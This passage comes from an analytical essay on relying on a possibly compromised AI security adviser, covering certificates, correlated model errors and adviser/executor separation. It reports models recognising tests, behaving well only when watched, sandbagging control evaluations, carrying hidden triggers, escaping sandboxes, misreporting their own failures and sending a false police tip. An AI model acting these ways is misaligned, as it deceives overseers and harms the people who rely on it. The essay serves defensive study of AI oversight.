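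These results come from cybersecurity exercises, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. They are still a good reason not to judge how a model will act by its answers to questions. The network model might correctly explain why nobody should isolate the payroll server on payday, then isolate it that evening to close an alert. Its advice may also get worse when it has a task to finish. If so, the analyst should trust its advice less on an alert it is already handling than on one it has just seen.

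### Fewer violations, more suspicion

Anthropic's newer models have done much better in tests of whether they are inclined to break rules. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs across 100 simulated scenarios. In the same scenarios, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5.2 wasn't part of that study, but in AISI's sandbox test it was better than earlier models at escaping unnoticed when researchers told it to try. So a developer's models can become less inclined to break rules even as they become more able to.

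The newer models also recognized tests more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't confidently attribute the low rates to better alignment. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of cases and broke the rules in 3% of all cases. If it broke the rules only when it didn't suspect a test, it broke them in three-quarters of the other 4% of cases. If suspicion made no difference, it broke them in 3% of cases whether or not it suspected a test. Both possibilities are consistent with the two totals, so the totals alone can't establish whether suspicion changed the model's behavior.

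Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it suspected a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior.

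### Models that behave well only in tests

No test of a model's behavior before deployment can expose a model that behaves well whenever it is tested and badly at other times. But a model can only do this if it never mistakes a test for real work. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of the simulated scenarios, and the test exposed it easily. Recognizing a simulation also doesn't always make a model behave well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, yet it attacked in about a third of all its runs.

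A model can also mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even during real use. If such a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it will also behave well in some of its real work. The security team could encourage this mistake by building tests from its old alerts, so that tests and real work look alike.

Researchers can inspect a model's internals as well as test its behavior. Taylor, an AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks current methods, including such inspection, can usually find hidden goals that researchers have built into a model and that the model is aware of. But Taylor warns that oversight may be unusually easy today.

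Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was. The company attributes this to a gap in its testing, a simpler explanation than deception. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model's most worrying behavior appeared only once Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The institute concludes that tests before deployment are necessary, but that control should depend more on gradual release and live monitoring.

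A control evaluation depends on the model's effort, though not on its good behavior, since the testers tell the model to attack and give it no credit for restraint. They can easily spot and exclude a refusal, but a hostile model that attacked half-heartedly would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Testers can instead use a human expert or another model as the attacker, but then they must show that the substitute is at least as capable as the model they are worried about.

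Control evaluation thus replaces an assumption about the model's aims with one about its abilities. An assumption about abilities is usually easier to check, because developers train models to do well at ordinary work, and a model that hid an ability everywhere would be less useful to them. But it can also go out of date quickly. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that passed its test by reading an older model's reasoning may have much less to read in a newer one. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

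The reply is also stronger for actions than for advice. The company could repeat its test with each new model and count how often the payroll server went offline. To learn how often a hostile model could keep an infected server off the analyst's list, it would need analysts who didn't know about the test, enough time for the damage to appear, and a reliable record of which servers were infected.

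## Advice that can be checked, and second opinions

Some advice is safe to take even from an enemy, because the recipient can confirm it without relying on the source. The security team can't determine from a good record or a control evaluation whether its model is compromised, but it doesn't need to know this to use advice that it can confirm independently.

### An answer that comes with its own proof

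Suppose a source you distrust tells you that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both exactly, is 18. The source adds an equation:

18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198

You can check the answer in a minute:

- 252 is 14 × 18 and 198 is 11 × 18, so 18 divides both numbers.
- 4 × 252 is 1,008 and 5 × 198 is 990, so the equation is correct.
- Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, and therefore their difference, which is 18. A number larger than 18 can't divide 18, so no common divisor is larger.

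The answer is right even if the source is malicious or made a lucky guess. A malicious source could claim that the answer is 9, which divides both numbers. But it could not supply a correct equation for 9, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18. It would have to leave out the equation or give a false one, and you would notice either.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, call this extra information a *certificate* or witness, and a program that supplies one with every answer a *certifying algorithm*. The program finds the numbers 4 and −5 with an extended version of Euclid's algorithm. Dividing 252 by 198 leaves a remainder of 54, dividing 198 by 54 leaves 36, dividing 54 by 36 leaves 18, and dividing 36 by 18 leaves 0. Working back through these steps gives 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

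To check the answer, you only need to understand why the equation proves it, not know this method or why such an equation exists for every pair of numbers. In a talk also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn points out that a developer could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. That would suit a company whose supplier won't disclose how its model works.

With a certificate, the company therefore has to trust the checker instead of the source for that answer. If the checker works, a faulty source can't make the company accept a false answer. The checker is also usually much simpler than the program it checks.

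Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher came to this idea through a mistake in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs tested whether a network of points and lines could be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a crossing-free drawing of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw that way. The program supplied a drawing whenever it answered yes, but it gave no evidence when it answered no. The developers rewrote it so that every no came with a part of the network that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

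McConnell and colleagues wrote about bugs, but an enemy is harder to guard against. Unlike a bug, an enemy may try thousands of false certificates to find one that gets past the checker. A checker with a small flaw, like the early version of ScopeGate that accepted a payment amount that wasn't a number, might catch nearly every honest mistake and still accept an enemy's false certificate. The mathematics of the certificate is sound in both cases, so the extra care should go into the checker.

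### Proofs too long for anyone to read

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to programs from unknown suppliers. In their *proof-carrying code*, the recipient sets a safety rule, for example that a program must never write outside its own part of memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. If somebody alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered program obeys the rule. The company could demand such a proof for any log-search script its model writes.

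Mathematics now has much larger examples. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a gap. Wiles needed about a year to close it.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is too long for anyone to search for a deliberate flaw, but a search is unnecessary because Lean would have rejected any false step.

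In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks unchanged, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean over 24 days.

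Formalizing the proof in Lean exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) used a different route. About a hundred mathematicians had written the original proof in good faith. A check that doesn't rely on the source's loyalty can therefore catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones.

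### What the reader still has to trust

A computer-checked proof still depends on the checker. Lean's core, the kernel, checks every logical step, so an error in the kernel could let a false proof through. The kernel also has to run on a computer that the source doesn't control. If the company's model could alter that computer, it could make the screen show that the check had succeeded, even without a proof.

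Every proof also starts from *axioms*, statements it assumes without proof. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Other axioms can make a proof worthless. In 2019 the mathematician Floris van Doorn wanted to state the classification in Lean without proving it. Van Doorn's slides, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, show an added axiom that lets any statement pass without a proof. Van Doorn used it openly and for a good reason, but anyone could use it to "prove" that 1 = 2, and a suspect source could bury it in millions of lines. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, so the reader only has to check that list.

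The hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Specialists call a mismatch a *specification gap*. The risk is small for Fermat's theorem because the statement fits on one line. Anthropic also used a comparison program to confirm that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

The classification takes much longer to state. It lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual ones, and a formal version has to define them all. If somebody defined "simple group" so badly that no group fitted the definition, the statement that every simple group is on the list would be true because there would be no simple groups. Lean would then accept a one-line proof of it. Mathematicians have to read the definitions to rule this out, but the definitions are far shorter than the proof.

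An enemy who also writes the formal statement can exploit this gap by choosing one that is true and easy to prove and sounds like what the reader wanted to know. The company should therefore have a person write the statement, or at least read it word by word, even if the model supplies everything else.

### Certificates for advice about a network

For some questions about the company's network, the model can give proof of its answer that can be checked exactly. Suppose an analyst asks whether someone on the guest Wi-Fi could reach the payroll server, in any number of steps, using only connections that the firewalls allow. If the answer is yes, the model can list a route, and ordinary software can confirm that the firewalls allow each step.

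If the model answers that no device on the guest Wi-Fi can reach the payroll server, it can supply a group of machines that includes every guest device but not the server. The software then checks, in one pass over the allowed connections, that none leads from a machine in the group to one outside it. If none does, someone who starts inside the group can't get out through allowed connections, however many steps they take. McConnell and colleagues describe a related certificate that shows which parts of a network are connected.

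The software must get the list of allowed connections from the firewalls, not from the model, or the certificate will describe whatever network the model's list describes. There is also a specification gap, because the certificate covers only the listed connections, while the analyst wants to know whether an intruder could reach payroll by any route, including a stolen password or a forgotten modem that isn't on the list.

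A model's claim that a server is infected is easier to check than a claim that it is clean. To support "infected", the model can name the file that contains the intruder's program, and an analyst can inspect it. The analyst should still ask how the file got there, because an intruder who wanted the payroll server disconnected could have planted it. No single file can prove that a server is clean, because that claim covers everything on the server.

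The team can replace the claim that server 14 is "clean" with a narrower one that software can check. For example, software could confirm that every program on the server matches the fingerprint published by its maker, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would rule out many kinds of infection, but not an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses only the programs already there.

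| The model's advice | What would confirm it | What the team still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No allowed route leads from the guest Wi-Fi to payroll | A group of machines that no allowed connection leaves | The list of connections |
| This script only reads logs | A proof that a computer checks | The definition of "only reads" |
| Server 14 is infected | The intruder's program, at the place the model named | The analyst's judgment of the program and its origin |
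| Server 14 is clean | No complete certificate; fingerprints rule out some infections | The model, for the rest |
| Isolating payroll tonight is worth the disruption | No certificate | Somebody's judgment |

Certificates for single answers also don't show that a list is complete. The model could prove that three servers are infected and not mention a fourth. The classification of finite simple groups includes a proof that its list is complete, and Axiom notes that much of the difficulty lies in that proof. Such a proof is possible because mathematicians can define exactly what a simple group is, whereas nobody has a definition of "intruder" that covers every trick an intruder might use.

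For the network, certificates protect the team better against false alarms than against false reassurance, but they are still worth having because they save time. If an analyst can confirm a well-supported "infected" verdict in five minutes instead of twenty, she can do 32 investigations in the time eight used to take, or do fewer and use the remaining time to check servers the model classified as clean.

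### Second opinions and correlation

For the rest of the advice, the team could ask another reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in the model's advice. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the errors.

Reviewers often miss the same things, and *correlation* measures how strongly their misses go together. Score each reviewer 1 for an error they miss and 0 for one they catch, and let m be the share that each of them misses. The variance of each reviewer's score is then m(1 − m). The covariance of the two scores is the share that both miss minus m², the share that both would miss if they were independent. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance:

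ρ = (share both miss − m²) / [m(1 − m)]

Rearranging gives

share both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. So 5.5% of the errors get past both reviewers, compared with 1% if the reviewers were independent.

| Correlation | Errors both reviewers miss | Chance that one misses an error the other has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% |
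| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 78% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer still cuts missed errors almost in half. But the company may wrongly expect a 1% failure rate and set its other safeguards accordingly.

People who do the same job separately can make the same mistakes, although engineers once hoped that separation would make their errors independent. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together. They ran each version on a million test cases, and the versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some of the programmers had made equivalent mistakes, often in the hardest parts of the problem.

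### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On another set, with more answers to choose from, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

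Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An organization that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

These percentages show how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They are not correlations as used in the formula above, because they don't show how often both models are wrong. They don't help the security team, because a server is either infected or clean, so two models that are both wrong about it will always give the same answer. The team would need to know how often both models are wrong about the same server.

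*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured correlation directly, using 50 yes-or-no questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Ten agents were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, a thousand would be equivalent to only about 1.5. A simulated market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. If the company has ten copies of its model vote on server 14, a unanimous vote will be much weaker evidence than it appears.

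Models from different suppliers can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how much the models' reasoning has in common. If two sensible forecasters independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points in the same direction, because neither could have known. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. A question about what is on a server tonight depends less on chance, so the models' errors might be less correlated.

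Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raises a more general objection. Two models that share no fault may still fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose that one error in ten is very hard to spot, and that each reviewer misses 82% of these but only 2% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall. Even if they work independently on every case, 6.8% of the errors get past both, more than in the example with a correlation of 0.5.

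The reason two reviewers make the same mistake matters for deciding what to fix. If the two models share a fault, replacing one of them will help, but if the cases are hard, a new model may struggle with the same ones. Until the company fixes the problem, the effect on payroll is the same whatever the reason both reviewers missed the infected server.

### Second opinions about a hostile adviser

All these figures describe unintentional errors on ordinary questions. A low correlation between such errors is weak evidence about deliberate errors. Suppose two models are independent except for a shared hidden trigger that makes both miss the same one error in 10,000. Their measured correlation would be about 0.001, which no practical test could distinguish from zero. The company might conclude that its two reviewers were independent, but both would fail when the intruder used the trigger.

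A second opinion is more useful if only one of the models is compromised. In the prediction-market study, the researchers told some agents to bet against the truth. Their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest agents, so when one kind was wrong, the other was more likely to be right. A hostile adviser and an honest reviewer should disagree on some of the cases that matter, and the analyst can spend the night's eight investigations on those. But the hostile agents in that study lied routinely. An adviser that lies once a year would add a single disagreement to hundreds of honest disagreements.

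Giving the reviewer different evidence does more to make its opinion independent than using a different model. If both models read server 14's own logs, an intruder who controls the server can fool both by editing one file. If the reviewer instead reads the network equipment's records, which show every connection the server made, the intruder has to tamper with two systems to fool both. The reviewer also shouldn't see the adviser's verdict before giving its own, because it may adopt the adviser's.

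### Models that judge their own work

A model that reviews its own advice has the same blind spots it had when it gave the advice, and it may also be biased in its own favor. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same supplier, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They gave too little credit to more accurate models because they mistook correct answers for errors. For the same reason, an older, weaker model that the company trusts would raise some false alarms when checking a newer adviser.

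Besides shared mistakes, another cause is that models can favor their own judgments and those of related models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses earlier studies in which researchers found this preference even after allowing for differences in quality. The reason may be familiarity, since a model's own writing fits the patterns it has learned.

This preference is a problem for a company that asks its model to settle disagreements. If an analyst thinks server 14 is infected and the model has labeled it clean, asking the model to weigh both arguments gives its own side an advantage. Removing the names from the arguments may not be enough, because the model may still favor the one written in its own style.

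### Advice about the adviser itself

The company will also have questions about the model's own permissions, logs and safety tests. The model may have the most information about all three, including which tools it uses and where they fail, but it also has the most to gain from a wrong answer. Bad advice about what the model is allowed to do can cause more harm than bad advice about server 14, which exposes only that server, because it can weaken every later check.

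*Permissions.* Several defenses against prompt injection have an agent's own model write the rules that contain it. In Progent, the monitor that Narisetty and colleagues attacked, a model writes a policy from the user's request and updates it after each tool call, and ordinary software enforces the policy. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested this approach by running Progent with 15 openly available models on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES.

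The policies let at least one attack through on 14 of the 15 models. In total, 676 of 13,935 attacks (4.9%) succeeded, compared with 16.7% when the agents had no defense. But the policies also interfered with legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks completed without an attacker from 59.4% to 43.8%. Two other defenses in which a model writes the limits, IPIGuard and DRIFT, failed on 13 and 11 of the models, respectively.

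The software enforced each policy correctly, so the failures came from what the models had written. Xu and colleagues attribute them to mistakes, not hostility. A hostile model could do worse, since it could choose which gap to leave. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A stronger model might write better rules, although the results show no sign of this within the range tested. In one family, the success rate of attacks under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest.

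In Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, ordinary software rather than the model derives the rules from the tools' descriptions. The agent must commit to its consequential actions before it reads any outside data, and the software then allows a payment, for example, only if the user's request stated the recipient and the amount. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, although, as in the FIDES tests, the count leaves out attacks that change only the text of the agent's answer. The agents completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% without a defense.

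The security team couldn't copy this exactly, because nobody knows in the evening which laptop will need isolating overnight. The team could instead have the alerting software identify the laptop, and refuse requests to isolate any other machine.

The team can still ask the model about permissions if they can check the answers. The kind of certificate used for the guest Wi-Fi also works here. The model can list everything it can reach or trigger through its accounts and tools, and software can confirm that no permission leads from anything on that list to isolating a server. The software would reject the certificate because of the old script that isolates any machine named in an urgent ticket, but only if the script is among the connections it checks.

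There is no checkable proof of whether the model needs a certain permission. The team can remove the permission and see what stops working, although a compromised model could fail on purpose. Running the same job with another supplier's model would help to distinguish a real need from a deliberate failure. Until the team knows, it can accept the model's advice to narrow the model's own permissions more readily than advice to widen them.

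Ordinary software can prove that nobody has altered a log of the model's actions since it was made. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. The team can still detect a rewrite of the whole log if it has stored a recent fingerprint where the model can't reach it.

This certificate doesn't show that the system recorded everything the model did, or that the reasons the model gave were its real ones. It also doesn't verify the model's summaries. If the team asks the model what it did last month, the model can leave out the one night that matters, and the chain of fingerprints will still be intact. The team would do better to have a fixed program count the actions and pick entries at random for an analyst to read.

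A model can help run the safety tests that people use to decide how far to rely on it or similar models. METR already depended on an OpenAI model to analyze the Hugging Face break-in, and one of the model's accounts was substantially misleading. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what looks like an entirely innocent error. While testing models on the kind of work its own staff do, the research group Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

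That mistake made the tested models look weaker than they were. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it would make a model look safer than it is. Someone who read only Astra's conclusion would have no reason to suspect the limit, but opening a few of the empty runs would probably reveal the problem quickly.

A model can also overlook its own faults without hiding them. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers gave small models a quirk about either Italian food or submarines. They then used these models, and a control model with neither quirk, to describe other models' internal activity in words.

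| Quirk in the audited model | Accuracy of an auditor with the same quirk | Accuracy of an auditor with the other quirk | Accuracy of an auditor with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian food | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Submarines | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Across all seven training methods in the study, each auditor missed the quirk it shared with the model it was auditing and caught the other one. The models were very small and their quirks were artificial, so the numbers may not apply to commercial models. The results still suggest that a model is a poor choice to audit a copy of itself, even if it has no tendency to protect the copy.

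The model can safely help with tests whose results the testers can check themselves. If it finds a way to isolate the payroll server without approval, the testers can repeat the steps in their copy of the network and watch the server go offline. This doesn't require trusting the model, so they can ask it for as many weaknesses as it can find. If it reports that it searched for a week and found none, they can't check that claim the same way, so they should give the same job to people and to a model from another supplier.

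## Ways of arranging the two roles

The checks described so far would have less to catch if the company divided the work differently. Currently, one model both advises the analyst and isolates laptops. The company could instead run two copies of that model, use a different model for each role, or take away the adviser's tools and let a simple program carry out a short list of actions.

### How far one compromise reaches

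Giving both roles to one model is the most convenient choice. A model that has just read a laptop's logs can isolate the laptop within seconds, without explaining the case to anyone. But a single compromise then affects the action, the reasons for it and the report of it. The model could isolate an analyst's laptop during an attack and falsely report that the laptop was infected. The analyst has to check both the action and the explanation against records the model can't change.

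One copy of the model could read the logs and advise while a second copy has access to the tools and acts. This helps against prompt injection if the acting copy never sees the logs. If the advising copy can send only a machine's number and one of a few commands, a sentence that an intruder planted in the logs might still change the number, but it couldn't reach the acting copy as a new instruction. If the copies exchange free text, the advising copy may pass the sentence on.

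Two copies give little protection against bad training or altered weights, since both have the same faults. The acting copy also knows less about each case, so it is less likely to notice that a request makes no sense. Someone has to check what passes between the copies and make sure they have no other way to communicate, because intended isolation can fail, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

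Models from two suppliers are less likely to share a fault, but the company then has two models that might be compromised. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being compromised through its training, independently of the other. The table shows how likely each kind of danger is.

| What the harm requires | One model, or two copies of it | Models from two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile adviser | 5% | 5% |
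| A hostile actor | 5% | 5% |
| Both at once | 5% | 0.25% |
| At least one of them | 5% | 9.75% |

Using two suppliers greatly reduces the risk of any harm that needs both roles, such as isolating the analysts' laptops and convincing the analysts that this was necessary. But it nearly doubles the chance that at least one model is hostile. The benefit also depends on whether the acting model will refuse requests. If it does whatever the adviser requests, a hostile adviser can cause these harms even when the acting model isn't hostile.

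An acting model that questions requests will sometimes refuse good ones. The company must retest the pair whenever either supplier changes its model. A person has to look into the cases where the models disagree. They also have to check a sample of the cases where the models agree, because both may have read the same planted text.

The remaining arrangement pairs an adviser that has no tools with an *executor*, an ordinary program that accepts only a few commands, such as "isolate this laptop" and "reconnect this laptop". If the executor automatically obeys the adviser, the adviser effectively has tools again. The protection comes from keeping the list of commands short, limiting how often the executor will carry them out, and requiring a person to confirm the disruptive ones. A compromised adviser can then cause only the harm that those commands allow, and it can't alter the executor's records.

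The company loses flexibility. The best response to an unfamiliar attack might be to block one user from one shared folder, and if nobody put that on the list, an analyst must do it by hand. The analyst also has to check the disruptive commands and any claim from the adviser that leads to no command, such as that a server is clean.

### Isolating a laptop

For an ordinary employee's laptop, any of these arrangements will do if the company limits the number of isolations. Suppose the limit is ten a night, and an employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated loses an hour of work. A hostile model could waste at most ten hours of work in a night, and the employees' complaints would expose it the next morning.

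Requiring approval would be a greater burden than that. Sixty overnight laptop alerts, at twenty minutes each, would take the analyst twenty hours to check. The company should therefore let the software isolate laptops without approval, except those belonging to security staff.

The executor suits this job well because isolating a laptop is always the same operation. A second supplier's model would add expense and prevent little harm. Infected laptops that the model leaves connected are a bigger worry, because nobody complains about them. An analyst can find some of them by checking a few dismissed alerts at random.

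### Shutting down the payment system

Deciding whether to shut down the system that pays staff and suppliers is much harder, because either mistake would do serious harm and there seems to be no time to check, though there is often more time than it appears.

Suppose the model reports an intruder on the payment system, and the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the report is true. A needless shutdown would cost $200,000, and a real intruder would steal $100,000 for every hour the system stayed up. Shutting down at once therefore has an expected cost of $140,000 (70% of $200,000), and waiting has an expected cost of $30,000 an hour (30% of $100,000). A check that would settle the question is worth waiting for if it takes less than about four hours and 40 minutes.

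If the intruder could steal $1 million an hour, the limit would fall to 28 minutes, and a twenty-minute check would still be worthwhile, but only just. The analyst should take the hourly figure from the payment records, not from the model, because a hostile model could exaggerate it to make checking look too slow.

The company can also let the adviser trigger a short emergency hold but leave any longer, more disruptive one to a person. At the adviser's request, the executor could hold all outgoing payments for thirty minutes, then release them automatically unless a person extends the hold. This stops a thief at once and does little harm if the alarm is false. A hostile adviser could request one hold after another, so the executor should allow only one a night without a person's approval. It should also refuse a hold that would make the company miss its bank's deadline for payroll.

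With this command available, the adviser doesn't need the power to shut the system down. The analyst can use the thirty minutes to read the network equipment's records, which the payment system can't alter, and to consult a model from another supplier.

A hostile model might also fail to report an intruder who is changing suppliers' bank details. The payment software should therefore alert the analyst directly when, for example, several suppliers' account numbers change in one evening.

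### Choosing next year's security strategy

When managers ask a model what the security team should concentrate on next year, it needs no tools to answer, so removing its tools doesn't protect them from misleading advice. An adviser that works alongside a restricted executor can mislead them just as well as a model that controls the whole network.

The possible harm is also easy to underestimate, because the strategy might list kinds of alert that analysts are allowed to skip. At forty server alerts a night, the company gets 14,600 a year. If the managers take the model's advice to skip a kind that makes up 5% of these, nobody will look at 730 alerts a year, and missing one may be enough to let an intruder in. The managers might not connect a break-in months later with the strategy, and even if they did, an honest adviser could have made the same recommendation.

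Unlike the analyst on the night shift, the managers have time. They can write down their own priorities before they read the model's. They can also ask a model from another supplier for a plan, without showing it the first one, and examine where the two differ. Parts of any plan rest on things people can count, such as last year's intrusions that began with a stolen password. The managers can fund the plan in stages and keep some money back in case the early results are poor.

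Even with these precautions, someone must still judge which risks matter most, and two models trained on similar text may give the same fashionable answer. The managers need people who know enough about security to reject a bad plan even when it is well written. They should also draft the part about the model's own permissions without its help.

### Nadella's case for trusting the model least

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made the best-known recent argument for separating the roles. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued in October that companies should assume any advanced model they use could be compromised, and contain it from the start. He wants them to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

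Nadella argues that engineers could trace a traditional program's behavior to particular lines of code, but they can't trace a model's answer to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. Nadella concludes that a supplier's assurances don't relieve the customer of responsibility, and that the controls must be outside the model.

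*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) sets out seven principles, most of which do more to limit a model's actions than to protect the people who take its advice.

| Principle | What it would mean for the network | Protection against false advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | Another supplier's model reviews important verdicts | Some, if the models don't share the fault |
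| Observe everything | Every isolation leaves a tamper-proof record that people can read | Little, because an accurate record can contain a false verdict |
| Verifiability | The company keeps testing the whole system, including attacks and failures | Some, if the tests include the analysts' decisions |
| Independent controls | The company decides what the model can access and do | None directly |
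| Independent auditability | Auditors use evidence that the model doesn't control | Good for past advice, if the evidence survives |
| Containment | An authorized person can stop the model in the middle of a task | Stops new advice but doesn't undo the old |
| Incident disclosure | Those affected learn promptly what failed | Helps the company find decisions to reopen |

The essay does recognize the adviser role. It warns against simply accepting or rejecting a model's recommendations, and against letting a model verify its own work. It supports using models to test one another, but notes that this can leave one opaque model inside opaque software, watched by another opaque model, an arrangement Nadella calls "nested black boxes". So buying a different model for each role wouldn't satisfy him unless ordinary software also limited what both could do.

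Nadella also considers it non-negotiable that people can read a model's written reasoning, though he adds that this isn't dependable enough by itself. He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". This is sound advice in the security engineer's sense of "trust", because fewer things then go wrong when the model fails. It is harder to follow for the strategy, where the company wants the model's judgment because the company can't check everything.

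The emergency brake has a similar limit. If an analyst stops the model halfway through a payment shutdown, the model will issue no more commands, but the analyst will still believe what it has already said. Stopping halfway can also leave some machines disconnected and others running, so the executor should be able to finish or reverse each step without the model.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the essay followed a series of incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. Outside controls could have stopped that message by restricting whom the model could contact, but a fixed policy could not have judged whether the tip was true.

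### Asking the model to put human control first

A month before the essay, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the models must not resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorized people. They must stay within the goals that operators set and must not let web pages or other outside material change their core rules. If a model delegates work to other AI systems, those systems must observe at least the same limits.

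The draft also addresses models that go too far to finish a task. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that any violation would count as a failure. A model that got around the approval rule to isolate the right server would therefore have failed, even if it had stopped the intruder.

Rules inside the model can cover things that no executor can. The draft forbids deception and concealed actions, so a model that followed it would not deliberately leave an infected server off the list. An outside program can't enforce such a rule because it can't identify the infected servers.

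But the rules work only if training instills them and nobody later removes them. A compromised model may have learned something else, and an intruder who can alter the weights can also weaken the model's adherence to the code. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the draft also applies only to Microsoft's own models, not to those Microsoft hosts for other developers. Microsoft intends to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

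Rules of this kind also hinder defenders. The draft forbids help with cyberattacks, including code that exploits a weakness. A security team sometimes needs such code to test its own servers for vulnerabilities, and a model that applied the rule strictly would refuse to write it.

### Relying on the model's character

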